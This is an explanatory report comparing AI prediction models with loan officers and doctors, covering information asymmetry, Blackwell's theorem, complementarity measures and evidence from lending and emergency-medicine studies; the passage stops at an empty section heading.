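# What human experts add when an AI system has more information than they do, in lending and medicine

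## What it means for a model to have more information than an expert

Lenders and hospitals use AI systems to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Such a system, called a *model* in this report, bases its prediction on recorded data about the case, and can take in far more data than a loan officer or a doctor could read. The loan officer or doctor, called the *expert*, may still decide the case, or may act as a *reviewer*, who checks the model's output and can change it. Having "more information" can mean several quite different things, and what the expert adds depends partly on which is meant.

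### One loan application and one patient

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a lender in Zhejiang, in eastern China, that uses both a model and a loan officer to assess applications, such as a shop owner's request for several hundred thousand yuan. The model first recommends approval or refusal, along with an amount, an interest rate and a term. It uses more than 20,000 variables, including the applicant's personal details, the financial statements of the business, the central bank's credit registry, data from commercial vendors, records of the applicant's spending and any earlier loans from the lender. A loan officer then holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and makes the final decision. The officers' written comments suggest that they learn things such as the state of the applicant's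 supply chain, whether relatives would help with repayment, the reasons for a lawsuit and who recommended the applicant.

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, describe a hypothetical case in which a radiologist and a model each assess a possible cancer. The model works from the pixels of an X-ray and was trained on a great variety of earlier scans. The radiologist looks at the image too, but may also have spoken to the patient and read the medical record. The radiologist diagnoses a malignant tumour and the model finds no cancer. Both are wrong, because the tumour is benign. The two might have reached the right diagnosis if the radiologist had learned which regions of the scan drove the model's answer, or if the model had received the patient's history.

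The number of variables in a model is a poor guide to whether they include what the loan officer or the radiologist knows. Upstart, a US company whose lending models more than 100 banks and credit unions use, put its count at over 2,500 in March 2026. It counts an applicant's reported savings as one variable and savings divided by the loan amount as another. The ratio may well help the model predict, but anyone who has the two numbers can calculate it. Other variables add new facts. The CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, noted that Upstart's model adds education and employment history to the traditional credit data. Even a longer list of such variables may not include the story behind a lawsuit.

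Some facts are also difficult to record. Liberti and Petersen (2018) call information *hard* when it comes as numbers that mean the same thing to everyone, whoever collected them. *Soft information* loses something when a lender reduces it to a number, because its meaning depends on the setting and on the person who gathered it. A bank can document that a borrower paid on time, but it cannot fully document that the borrower is honest, because that conclusion rests on many small observations and on the loan officer's own standards. The bank could ask officers to score honesty, but one officer's 3 may be another's 4. Officers also often do not know what will matter until they talk to the borrower, so the bank cannot include a question about it on the form in advance.

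Soft information can become hard information. Liberti and Petersen describe how American credit agencies of the nineteenth century collected opinions from local merchants, lawyers and bankers and turned them into ratings that distant sellers could use. Much of what a loan officer learns in an interview today could also be turned into hard information, though some context would be lost.

*Private information* is any fact about the case that the expert has and the model's data do not contain. Unlike soft information, it can be hard information, such as a patient's written history. That history is private to the radiologist if the hospital gives the model only the image, and it stops being private when the hospital connects its records system to the model.

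"More information" can therefore mean that the model has a larger number of facts, or that its facts include all of the expert's and others besides. Only the second meaning supports the conclusion that the expert has no facts to contribute. There are three possible relations between the two sets:

- **The model's data contain everything the expert knows.** An officer who sees only the credit file that the model has already processed is in this position. The best possible prediction from the model's data cannot then be worse than the best possible prediction from the expert's, because a predictor can always ignore the surplus. A real model may fall short of the best possible one.
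- **The two sets overlap.** The Zhejiang officer and the model share the application, but only the model draws on all 20,000 variables and only the officer was at the meeting. The radiologist is in the same situation.
- **The two sets are separate.** A doctor who has examined a patient but has not seen the scan, working beside a model that has nothing else, shares no facts with it. This is probably rare, since experts can usually open the file.

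Even when the expert's information only partly overlaps with the model's, the expert's extra facts may not help to predict the outcome. For example, a loan officer may know that a borrower is having trouble with a supplier, but that trouble may already show up as late payments in the credit registry data the model uses. A statistical test of conditional independence can assess whether the expert's facts still help to predict the outcome once the model's data are taken into account.

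### Three things a person can add

Private information is one of three contributions that an expert can make to a decision.

1. *Private information*: facts about the case that the model's data lack.
2. *Processing*: turning given facts into a prediction. Two parties with identical facts can differ in it, as two radiologists do when they disagree over one scan.
3. *Judgement*: deciding how good or bad each possible outcome of a decision is. It adds no facts about the case and leaves the prediction as it was.

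Experience belongs under processing. Upstart's model learned from 110 million monthly repayment events, and an officer has a career of past borrowers, but neither stock of cases contains a fact about the applicant now at the desk. (In their radiology example Hemmer and colleagues count the training cases as information that only the model has, so usage varies on this point.)

Judgement is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a lender gains 12 if a borrower repays and loses 60 if the borrower defaults. Lending pays, on average, as long as the probability of default is below

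gain / (gain + loss) = 12 / (12 + 60) ≈ 17%.

An applicant with a 12% risk of default gets the loan. Suppose a manager then decides to also count the harm a default would do to the borrower's family, and puts it at another 60. The limit falls to 12/132, about 9%, so the lender refuses the same applicant, even though nobody has learned anything new about them and the prediction is still 12%.

The Zhejiang lender had used a fully automated system since 2021, but Chinese regulators capped interest rates, which made it harder to offset a high risk with a high rate. The system then refused too many applicants for the firm, which put loan officers back into the process in mid-2023. Chen and colleagues describe the problem as one of the terms on which the firm could accept risk, and do not report that the model had become worse at predicting default.

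In everyday use, "judgement" covers processing as well as the weighing of outcomes. Goldschein's *How Upstart Works*, an August 2026 article on the company's website, contrasts the algorithm with "a loan officer's judgment, which can vary by individual". Most of that variation is in officers' estimates of the risk. Chen and colleagues also include private information when they write that people can make judgements from inputs that are hard to quantify. A better model can replace a person's processing, but better predictions don't determine how bad a default is, so from here on judgement means only the weighing of outcomes.

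### Measuring what the two achieve together

*Complementarity* means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone. A doctor who improves with a model's help but still makes more mistakes than the model would alone does not meet this standard.

Hemmer and colleagues turn the idea into two quantities. Let E be the expert's average loss over a set of cases when working alone, M the model's, and T the loss of the two together. The loss can be any measure of how far a decision lies from the correct one; for yes-or-no decisions it is simply the error rate. Complementarity requires that T be smaller than both E and M. Then:

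complementarity potential = min(E, M)

complementarity effect = min(E, M) − T

The potential is the gap between a perfect record and the record of the expert or the model, whichever is better. The effect is how much of that gap the two close by working together, and it is negative if they do worse together than the better one does alone.

The potential has two parts. Here e and m are the expert's and the model's losses on a single case, and the model is assumed to be better overall. The *inherent* part is the average of max(0, m − e), the loss the expert would have avoided. The *collaborative* part is the average of min(e, m), the loss that remains even if someone always picks the better of the two answers. The two parts add up to M, the model's average loss.

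Some invented figures for 1,000 loan applications show how this works.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 800 | 100 |
| Model wrong | 40 | 60 |

The model is wrong in 100 cases and the expert in 160, so M is 10%, E is 16%, and the complementarity potential is 10 percentage points. The inherent part is 4 points, from the 40 cases that only the expert gets right. The other 6 points come from the 60 cases that both get wrong.

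Now suppose the expert sees the model's recommendations and makes the final decisions. The expert corrects 30 of the 40 errors they could have caught, but also overturns 15 correct recommendations. The pair makes 100 − 30 + 15 = 85 errors, so T is 8.5% and the complementarity effect is 1.5 points, or 15% of the potential. This counts as success, but the gain would have disappeared if the expert had wrongly overturned 30 of the model's 900 correct recommendations, or one in thirty. An expert who is worse than the model overall can improve the model's decisions only by being selective about when to intervene.

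The 60 shared errors are harder to correct. With only two possible answers, the expert and the model agree whenever both are wrong, so no disagreement prompts a second look. If a diagnosis has several possible answers, they can both be wrong and still disagree, as in the imagined cancer case, where "malignant" and "no cancer" might together have led to "benign".

Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity to two sources. *Information asymmetry* means that either party has facts the other lacks. In one of their experiments, for example, participants saw photographs of houses that were not available to the model pricing them. *Capability asymmetry* means that the parties process the same facts differently. These correspond closely to private information and processing. The framework has no counterpart to judgement, because it starts from a correct answer for each case and a fixed measure of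 loss, which someone has to choose first. In the table above, refusing a sound borrower counts as much as lending to one who defaults. A lender who thinks defaults are far worse might prefer a human-AI pair that makes more errors in total but lends to fewer borrowers who default.

### Scores, overrides and missing outcomes

For each case, a model usually outputs a *risk score*, a numerical estimate of how likely the outcome is. Upstart says its model predicts the likelihood of default or early repayment for each month of a loan.

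Researchers often summarise the quality of such scores with the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two borrowers who later defaulted had scores of 30% and 12%, and three who repaid had 20%, 8% and 5%. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer gives six pairs, and the defaulter has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Doubling every score would leave the AUC unchanged, even though the model would predict twice as many defaults. The AUC also does not account for how serious each kind of error is, so a high AUC is evidence of good ranking but not of good judgement.

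An *override* is a human decision that differs from the model's recommendation. Overrides can be very common. Chen and colleagues report that the model had recommended refusal for 61% of the loans that officers at the Zhejiang lender approved in 2024. An officer may override the model after learning something at the meeting, reading the same file differently, or accepting a risk that the model's settings ruled out, and the decision alone does not show which of these happened.

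The same study covers only approved loans because, if an officer refuses someone the model would have accepted, there is no repayment to observe. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. It affects both training models and evaluating people. Upstart reports in its *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025 that it extended its training data to people who had never borrowed through it, by matching their old Upstart applications to similar loans they took elsewhere. It claims that the gain in accuracy was more than 100 times as large on loans it had not previously won, but the letter gives no underlying figures. Matching applications this way cannot help with applicants whom every lender turned away.

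*Distribution shift* is a change in the world that makes a model's training data a poor guide to new cases. A recession can cause it for a credit model, and new scanning equipment can cause it for a model that classifies X-rays. Upstart publishes an index of economic conditions to help lenders account for how those conditions affect repayment. Adding more variables about each applicant gives little protection, because the relation between those variables and repayment has changed.

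### Three positions

Lending practice already differs. Upstart reports that more than 91% of its loans in the first quarter of 2026 involved no person on its side, while at the Zhejiang lender an officer makes every final decision. Such choices reflect three main views of the expert's role. The first is that the better-informed model should decide, because experts who intervene introduce more errors than they remove. The second is that experts should take part in the decision because they know facts about the case that are missing from the data. The third is that the human role rests on judgement and accountability, which a model does not supply however much information it has.

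## The argument for letting the better-informed model decide, and the evidence from lending

Supporters of letting the better-informed model decide argue that an expert who has no information beyond the model's data can only make its decisions worse. Their argument rests on a theorem about the value of information. They also cite a long series of comparisons between people and formulas, and an experiment in which a US car lender randomly assigned applications to either a model or its own staff.

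### The theorem

In the early 1950s the American statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision. He called the worse source a *garbling* of the better one if someone who had the better source could reproduce the worse one by adding random noise, without knowing anything else about the case. For example, a blurred copy of a photograph is a garbling of the original.

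Blackwell proved that a person who has the original can expect to do at least as well as a person who has only the garbled version, whatever the two stand to gain or lose. The person with the original can add the noise themselves and then follow the other person's rule, which gives the same average result. There may also be a better rule that uses the detail the noise destroyed. Conversely, if one source is not a garbling of another, it is more useful than the other for at least one decision.

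Now let X be the data a credit model uses and V a loan officer's opinion of the same applicant. Suppose the opinion depends only on X and on things that have nothing to do with repayment, such as the officer's mood. Then

P(default | X, V) = P(default | X).

Once X is known, the opinion does not change the probability of default, so it cannot change the best decision either.

This can hold even when the officer is good at the job. Take the lender from the earlier example, who gains 12 when a borrower repays and loses 60 when one defaults, and suppose the data in X sort 300 applicants into three groups. The figures are invented.

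| Group | Applicants | Default rate | Average profit per loan | Number the officer would approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5% | 8.4 | 90 |
| B | 100 | 15% | 1.2 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 30% | −9.6 | 20 |

The officer's opinion helps predict default, since the 170 applicants the officer would approve default at a rate of about 11% and the other 130 at about 23%. But within group B the officer's choices are unrelated to default risk, so the 60 applicants the officer would approve and the 40 the officer would refuse both default at 15%.

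A lender who follows the model and lends to everyone in groups A and B makes a profit of 960. If the officer can veto the model's approvals, profit falls to 828, because the officer turns away 10 good borrowers in group A and 40 acceptable ones in group B. If the officer can also approve people the model refused, profit falls to 636. The lender therefore does best by ignoring the officer's opinion, although it would be well worth having if there were no model.

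### What the theorem takes for granted

The conclusion depends on the officer having no private information that bears on repayment. Suppose instead that the officer phoned the applicants in group B, then approved 60, who default at 9%, and refused 40, who would default at 24%. The average for the group is still 15%, and the model cannot distinguish the 60 from the 40. The officer's veto is valuable in this case, because lending only to the 60 earns 331 from group B instead of 120.

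The theorem also assumes that the model uses its data as well as possible. If it does not, an officer who processes information better could still improve its decisions.

Finally, the argument holds only if the officer and the lender want the same thing. Blackwell's result applies to any given set of gains and losses, but it can't be used to decide between the officer's set and the lender's if they differ. An officer may judge the harm of a default differently from the lender, or may have a worse reason to depart from the lender's aims, such as a bonus for each loan.

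Adding variables to a model makes the first condition more plausible, since it leaves fewer facts that only the officer knows. It helps with the second only if the model can use the added variables, and it has no effect on the third.

### Seventy years of people against formulas

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions that clinicians made by weighing facts about a person in their heads with predictions from a fixed formula that combined the facts by arithmetic. He found about twenty studies that allowed a comparison, on outcomes such as college grades and parole violations. The formula did at least as well as the clinician in nearly all of them.

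Dawes, Faust and Meehl returned to the question in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), when there were nearly 100 such studies, and reached the same conclusion. One of their examples compares human judges with a rule that used the same information. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg gave 29 judges the scores of 861 patients on a personality questionnaire and asked them to tell psychosis from neurosis. A rule that added three of the scores and subtracted two others was right 70% of the time, compared with 67% for the best judge. When Goldberg later let judges see the rule's answer, they improved, but they would have done better still by always following it.

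Dawes and colleagues concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. They accepted that some exceptions are real. For example, a formula may predict that someone will go to the cinema, but the clinician learns that the person has just broken a leg.

The largest count comes from *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. They were clearly better in a little under half of the studies, and about as many showed no real difference. Clinicians were clearly better in only eight. They also did relatively worse when the information included an interview, even though one would expect them to pick up something extra there.

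Because the formula and the expert often tied, this record is weak evidence that a formula will beat the expert in any given case, but strong evidence that a lender or hospital seldom loses accuracy by using one. A formula is also cheaper and gives the same answer to the same facts every time.

The formulas in this research outperformed the clinicians because they processed their information more consistently. Most formulas used a handful of facts, and the clinicians often had those facts and others, so the research does not show that having more data gives an advantage.

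### A randomised experiment in car lending

Automated lenders also tend to do better in comparisons between whole companies. Sarah Khoei, a researcher at the University of Kentucky, lists studies finding that they process loans faster without more defaults, discriminate less, and lend more to risky borrowers without a higher default rate. But customers choose where to apply, so an automated lender may have fewer defaults only because safer borrowers prefer it.

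*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) avoids this problem because it studies a lender that had already assigned its applications at random. The lender is a large US buyer of subprime car loans, which go to people with poor credit records. A customer agrees a price with a car dealer, who sends the loan application to several lenders at once. Interested lenders make offers, and the dealer picks the best one. An early draft of the study, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), puts the number of rival bids at three to ten.

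Until the end of 2012, employees called underwriters assessed every application and set the terms. The company then introduced a model that could do the whole job, and randomly assigned each new application to the model or an underwriter. Dealers and borrowers did not know this. Jansen and colleagues reported to a Federal Reserve conference in 2021 that about 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealers went through this process, and about 140,000 became loans.

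The underwriters' loans returned a profit of 26.4% on the money invested, and the model's returned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative improvement of 10.2%. The default rate was about 23.5% on the underwriters' loans and 1.6 percentage points lower on the model's, a relative reduction of 6.8%.

The model also charged more, by 0.44 percentage points of annual interest. On its own, this would be a reason to expect more defaults, because higher rates are harder to pay and safer borrowers can find a cheaper offer elsewhere. The model seems to have matched its prices to risk more closely. It also funded roughly as many loans as the underwriters did, so there is no sign that the company paid for the higher profit per loan with a large loss of business. (The comparison of numbers is rough, because managers came to trust the model and sent it more of the applications towards the end.)

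In the draft's figures, the two sets of loans defaulted at the same rate over the first 12 and 18 months, so a one-year experiment would have found no difference in defaults. The model's loans had 6.9% fewer defaults after 24 months and 8.3% fewer after 36 months.

Many of the loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so part of the profit figure is an estimate. Jansen and colleagues predicted the remaining payments with a separate credit model trained on more than 15 years of earlier loans. That credit model ranked borrowers only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.71, but the main result does not depend on it. Among the nearly 19,000 loans whose full term fell within the data, the lending model's advantage was 2.5 points, almost the same as in the main result.

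It is harder to tell which part of the job the model did better. The random draw made the two groups of applications alike, but not the two groups of loans, because each side chose its own bids and won only some of them. A lower default rate could come from choosing better borrowers, setting better terms, or losing auctions for borrowers who would have defaulted. In *Rise of the Machines* (2021), her comments on a 2021 version of the paper, Indarte of the Wharton business school also wanted to see the characteristics of rejected applicants, which would have helped confirm that the draw was random. These doubts matter less to a company that only wants to know which process makes more money.

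### Harder loans and the 125% limit

In the experiment, the underwriters did worst on difficult applications, such as those from borrowers with a past bankruptcy or an unstable income. Lenders that automate routine cases often send difficult ones to staff because they expect experienced people to be most useful there.

Jansen and colleagues split borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt-to-income ratio. The table shows the model's lead in profit, in percentage points.

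| | High debt | Medium debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low credit score** | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| **Medium credit score** | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| **High credit score** | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The model's lead is about twice as large for the riskiest borrowers as for the safest. A borrower who is nearly certain to default is very risky but easy to predict, so the researchers also measured how *complex* each loan was. They used older loans to estimate how far off a forecast of default was likely to be for that kind of borrower and car. The model's lead grew with complexity even after they accounted for the risk of default.

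They attribute this to people's limited ability to consider many factors at once. The effect of a low credit score may depend on income, the age of the car and the size of the loan, and an equation can apply all of those factors to every case.

The other large gap appeared at a threshold in the lender's rules. The *loan-to-value ratio* is the size of the loan divided by the value of the car, so a $12,500 loan on a $10,000 car has a ratio of 125%. Above 125%, the lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for high-risk borrowers. A higher rate makes a bid less likely to win, so an underwriter who wants to win bids has a reason to look for risky borrowers just below the limit, where the rules still allow a competitive rate.

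The underwriters' loans did cluster just below the 125% limit. Borrowers there were more likely to have been bankrupt, and the underwriters gave larger discounts relative to the model than they did at nearby ratios. Jansen and colleagues found that the model's profit was 7.5 percentage points higher than the underwriters' just below the limit, compared with 2.3 points higher at nearby ratios. The model's default rate just below the limit was also about 8 points lower after three years.

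The underwriters' pay may explain much of this. According to Indarte, they received an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly amount that depended on how their loans performed. The payment per contract, which could not influence the model, rewarded them for winning bids before the bad loans showed up.

Indarte also asked whether the results for complex loans are separate evidence of limited capacity. Bad loans may be easier to push through when they are complicated, so the same incentive could explain both findings. She proposed checking whether the clustering at 125% was stronger among complex loans, and whether the underwriters beat the model at maximising their own pay. If they did, they were processing the facts well enough but using them to increase their pay.

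### What the model and the underwriters could see

The model did better in this experiment, but it does not appear to have had more data than the underwriters. Jansen and colleagues describe it as an equation that weights risk factors such as credit score and income, with the weights estimated by regression. The underwriters used the same kinds of factor. They looked at the applicant's credit score, income, job, time at the current address and any past bankruptcy, and at the car's type and resale value. Dealers sometimes also gave them information that would help the borrower, so if either side had private information, it was probably the underwriters.

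The two sides differed in how they got from these factors to a price. The underwriters followed guidelines that sorted each borrower into a risk tier, and every borrower in a tier got the same interest rate. The equation could give each borrower a different estimate of risk. In Blackwell's terms, a tier is a garbling of the facts used to assign it, because anyone who has the facts can work out the tier, but no one can recover the facts from the tier alone. The underwriters read the detail on each application, but their employer's rules required them to discard much of it.

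The experiment is therefore strong evidence that this lender gained by replacing its underwriting process. It is weaker evidence about underwriters in general, since the company might have achieved some of the gain by keeping its staff, dropping the tiers and changing their pay. Any benefit from the underwriters' extra information did not make up for the other problems with the process.

The loans also come from one market and one period. Indarte asked whether a model would do as well in markets where soft information matters more, such as small-business lending. The data end before the pandemic, which disrupted many of the patterns that credit models had learned.

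### How few of the recorded facts loan officers use

A study of small-business lending in China comes closer to separating how loan officers process information from what information they have. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, had every recorded fact that the officers saw about each applicant. They worked for a company whose loans to small firms averaged about 55,000 yuan (some $8,000) between 2011 and 2015, and which had no scoring model at the time. Every borrower paid about the same interest rate, so once officers had approved an applicant, their main decision was how much to lend.

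Liu counted 70 facts in the file, such as age, industry, credit history and money owed by customers. They become 205 variables if each industry or level of education counts separately. The officers had all the information that Liu's model would have, and they could also look at photographs of the business and call the applicant or the applicant's family or colleagues.

Liu trained the model on some of the loans to predict repayment, then used it to reallocate the money lent in the rest. The total stayed the same, but borrowers with better predicted repayment got larger loans. In a 2020 version of the study, Liu reports that the officers' decisions earned a profit of 15.6% and the model's would have earned 21.5%.

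That second figure comes from a simulation, because nobody made the redistributed loans. Liu had to estimate how a larger or smaller loan would have changed each borrower's repayment. The company assigned applicants to officers at random, and some officers were more generous than others, so Liu could compare similar borrowers who received different amounts. The simulation leaves out applicants whom the officers refused. The difference in profit is large, but the evidence is less direct than that from the car-loan experiment.

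To find out why the officers fell behind, Liu built a second set of models that imitated how each officer responded to the recorded facts. Of the 205 variables, 147 helped to explain the repayment model's predictions, while individual officers used between 25 and 56. A weighted sum of the variables an officer used accounted for 83% to 92% of the variation in that officer's imitated decisions, but a weighted sum of all 147 accounted for only 66% of the variation in the repayment model's predictions. The rest came from nonlinear relationships and interactions between variables, as would occur if education mattered more in one industry than in another, and the officers largely missed these.

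Officers also reacted too strongly to striking figures. Liu looked at borrowers with at least one accounting figure among the worst 5% of all applicants, such as a large fall in cash flow. These borrowers did default more often, but officers tended to rank them lower than their full records justified, and lent them too little. More experienced officers were no better in this respect, and perhaps slightly worse.

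Limited attention may also affect which applicants get a careful review. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) found that loan officers at a major Chinese bank more often rejected applicants of low social and economic status without such a review when they were short of attention. A model's reviews do not become less careful during a busy week, but it can still treat these applicants badly if its training data lead it to.

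One of Liu's findings counts against a simple version of the case for the model. When Liu replaced the model with an ordinary linear regression on the same data, the simulated profit fell to 13.5%, below what the officers had achieved. Simple formulas did well in the studies that Meehl began, and an equation did well in car lending, but here a linear formula did not beat officers who could make phone calls.

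Liu also found signs that the officers knew something that was not in the file. The part of their decisions that the recorded facts could not explain still helped to predict a loan's profitability. The officers' opinions were therefore not a garbling of the model's data, so the theorem does not justify ignoring them. The model performed better because the officers lost more by processing the recorded facts badly than they gained from their calls.

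By Blackwell's ranking, these officers should have beaten the model, since they had all of its facts and others as well. The car-loan underwriters may also have had more information than the model. So the best evidence from lending for letting the model decide comes from cases in which it was probably not the better-informed party. This strengthens the practical case in one way, because a model that can beat people with the same facts or fewer should do better still with more. But these studies do not test how much the additional data help.

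### Giving the model more data

A credit model can get more data by learning from more past borrowers or by having more facts about the current one, and these have different effects.

Liu's study gives some idea of how much the number of past borrowers matters. The main model learned from loans made by all the officers, including some made later than the decisions it was judged on, an advantage no officer had. Liu also retrained the model each month on earlier loans only. The retrained model overtook the officers in the sixth month, and its lead then grew. In a stricter test, Liu trained a separate model on each officer's own past loans, so that it had no more cases to learn from than the officer did. These models still did better than the officers on average. Having more cases seems to have helped the main model, but it was not the main reason the model did better than the officers.

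New facts about the applicant usually come from what lenders call *alternative data*, meaning anything outside the traditional credit file, such as bank transactions, rent payments and records of how people use a website. A researcher can measure what this information adds by scoring the same people with and without it.

In *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), Tobias Berg and colleagues studied about 250,000 purchases at a German online shop that shipped goods before customers paid, which made each purchase a small loan. The shop had a credit bureau score for these customers. The researchers added ten simple facts from the website visit, including the type of device, the time of day, the e-mail provider and whether the customer had mistyped the e-mail address. The bureau score alone had an AUC of 0.683, the website facts alone had 0.696, and the two together had 0.736.

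The website data added so much because they overlapped little with the credit file. A loan officer would also struggle to use them, even if they appeared on the screen, since nobody learns from a career in lending how much riskier it is to lend to someone who shops at three in the morning from a particular kind of phone. The case for leaving the processing to a model is very strong for this sort of data.

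Such data may lose their value. A customer can open a new e-mail account in a few minutes, and some will do so if they learn that it lowers the price of a loan. A record of repaid debts is much harder to fake. Bank-account data are probably in between, since a person can move money around before applying but cannot easily invent years of wages.

These alternative data also leave out what an officer learns by talking to the applicant. If a lender's staff see only the file, the lender can add such data and be fairly confident that an officer's opinion has become a garbling of what the model uses. At a lender like the one in Zhejiang, where officers meet every applicant, the same data would improve the model's predictions, but the conversation might still add something.

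## What models trained on large clinical records see that one clinician does not

The models that did well in lending had roughly the same facts as the staff they competed with, or fewer. Some clinical models have much more data than any clinician, because hospitals and national health services keep records on millions of people for many years. These models can learn from more patients than a doctor meets in a career and use more of a patient's history than anyone reads during a visit. Some also find patterns in scans and heart tracings that people do not see.

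### Past patients, full histories and hidden signals

Heart attacks account for few emergency department visits, so a doctor gains experience with them slowly. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Only about 1,000 led to a test for a blocked coronary artery and then to treatment. At that rate, a doctor who saw 3,000 patients a year for 30 years would see fewer than 400 such cases, and would often never learn what happened to the patients who went home. A model can learn from all of the visits and from the patients' later records.

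In *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making*, Ribers and Ullrich (2024) used Danish health registers to train a model to predict whether a laboratory would find bacteria in a patient's urine sample. The model uses 1,557 variables about each patient, including past treatment, antibiotic purchases, earlier laboratory results, education and income. It also has the same information about the other members of the patient's household. A family doctor could in principle find out most of this, but is unlikely to ask during a short visit which antibiotics the patient's husband bought three years ago.

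The best-known hidden signal is for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes and raises the risk of stroke. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, usually looks normal when taken between episodes. Attia and colleagues (2019), at the Mayo Clinic, trained a model on normal-looking ECGs from about 180,000 patients. Some of these patients had atrial fibrillation on another ECG, and the model learned to distinguish their normal tracings from everyone else's with an AUC of 0.87. Ogut (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, notes that cardiologists could not detect the condition from the same tracings. The model could do so because its training labels came from the patients' other ECGs. If cardiologists had labelled the normal tracings by eye, the model would have learned only to copy their judgments.

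These advantages differ in kind. The Danish registers give a model more facts about the patient in front of the doctor. Attia's model had the same tracing as the cardiologist but processed it better, and records of many past patients also improve processing.

### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study is the most careful test of whether a model with a large clinical record can identify doctors' mistakes. It examines how doctors test for a blocked coronary artery, which may cause only nausea or a mild squeezing in the chest, symptoms it shares with acid reflux. Doctors can order a stress test, which monitors the heart under exertion, or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries and injects dye. Catheterisation costs tens of thousands of dollars and can itself cause a stroke or kidney failure, so doctors should reserve it for patients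 whose risk is high enough.

The hospital's doctors ordered one of these tests after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients later received treatment for a blockage. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment. It used 16,405 variables, all known at the start of the visit, such as the symptom the patient reported on arrival and two years of diagnoses, procedures and laboratory results. They then applied the model to patients who were not in its training data.

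Looking for unnecessary tests was fairly simple because the results were on record. Among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved, compared with about $46,000 among the fifth with the highest risk. The average of about $90,000 made testing look like good value overall, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life, the limit above which a test was counted as wasteful. That limit is a judgement about what a year of life is worth, and a higher one would make fewer tests look wasteful.

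Missed patients were harder to find because of selective labels. The model gave a high risk to many people the doctors had not tested, and nobody knew what a test would have shown. If its predictions were right, testing these people would have produced about 2,700 more positive results, ten times as many as the doctors had found in the same sample. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. The doctors had talked to the patients and looked at their ECGs, and the model had not. When the researchers added the ECG for patients who had one on file, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, including all the untested patients the model had put at highest risk.

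They therefore used the model only to pick out groups of patients, and judged the doctors by what happened to those groups. Over the next 30 days, they counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms, and blockages or heart damage that doctors diagnosed late. If the doctors had good reasons to think a group was safe, few of its members should have come to harm. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%.

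The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, so the doctors were right not to test most of them. But the rate was 15.6% in the highest of ten risk bands and 6.8% in the next, which together contained less than 1% of the untested patients.

The doctors might instead have recognised the danger but thought that these patients were too frail for treatment. The researchers had already left out people with signs of poor health, but a doctor may notice frailty that is not in the record. So the researchers looked at high-risk patients who had not even had an ECG, a cheap and harmless test that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. These patients had an event rate of 4.3%, so the doctors seem to have overlooked their risk.

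Differences between the hospital's shifts provided more direct evidence. Some shifts tested more patients than others, apparently because of who was working at the desk where patients first arrived, and the patients themselves were much alike across shifts. On average, more testing had no detectable effect on patients' health. But among patients with a high predicted risk, the death rate over the following year was about 2.5 percentage points lower, or about a third lower, on the shifts that tested most than on those that tested least. This comparison cannot show whether testing would help patients whom no shift would have tested.

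The doctors were therefore testing too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. The number of high-risk patients they missed is much less certain. The study's estimates of the additional tests needed range from 16% to nearly 100% of the number doctors already ordered. Both kinds of error also appeared in a sample of 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, although those records were not detailed enough to repeat every check.

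### Facts in the file that doctors do not use

The model found these errors even though the doctors had most of the information it used, plus several important facts it lacked. Payment cannot explain the whole pattern, because a hospital that earns money from each test has a reason to order too many but no reason to skip the patients who most need one. The most likely explanation is that the doctors processed the available facts badly.

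Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of linear models, each with more variables than the last. The model that best predicted test results used 224 variables, while the one that best predicted which patients the doctors would test used 49. The additional risk that the larger model detected helped predict test results but not the doctors' decisions to test. Overall, the doctors weighted the 49 variables about right, though they gave too much weight to obvious symptoms and tested patients with chest pain especially often.

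The loan officers in Liu's study also used only a fraction of the facts that helped predict repayment. The emergency doctors judged risk too simply, whereas Dawes, Faust and Meehl had blamed people for finding too many exceptions to a simple rule. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that the findings may differ because modern statistical methods can fit complex patterns that the older formulas left out.

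Even the model could not make good use of all 16,405 of its variables. Linear models with more than 224 variables predicted test results less well because they began to fit chance patterns in the training data. There were only 5,188 tested visits to learn from, so most of the variables could add little. A long history of each patient is most useful to a model that is also trained on a very large number of patients.

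It is debatable whether a fact is "available" to a doctor who has no time to look for it. An emergency doctor who never opens last year's blood test results in practice lacks that information, which is different from misreading it. A better display could solve the problem if the doctor were missing one or two important facts, but it would not help much with some 200 facts that each shift the risk slightly, because the doctor would still have to combine them.

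### How models learn from whole medical histories

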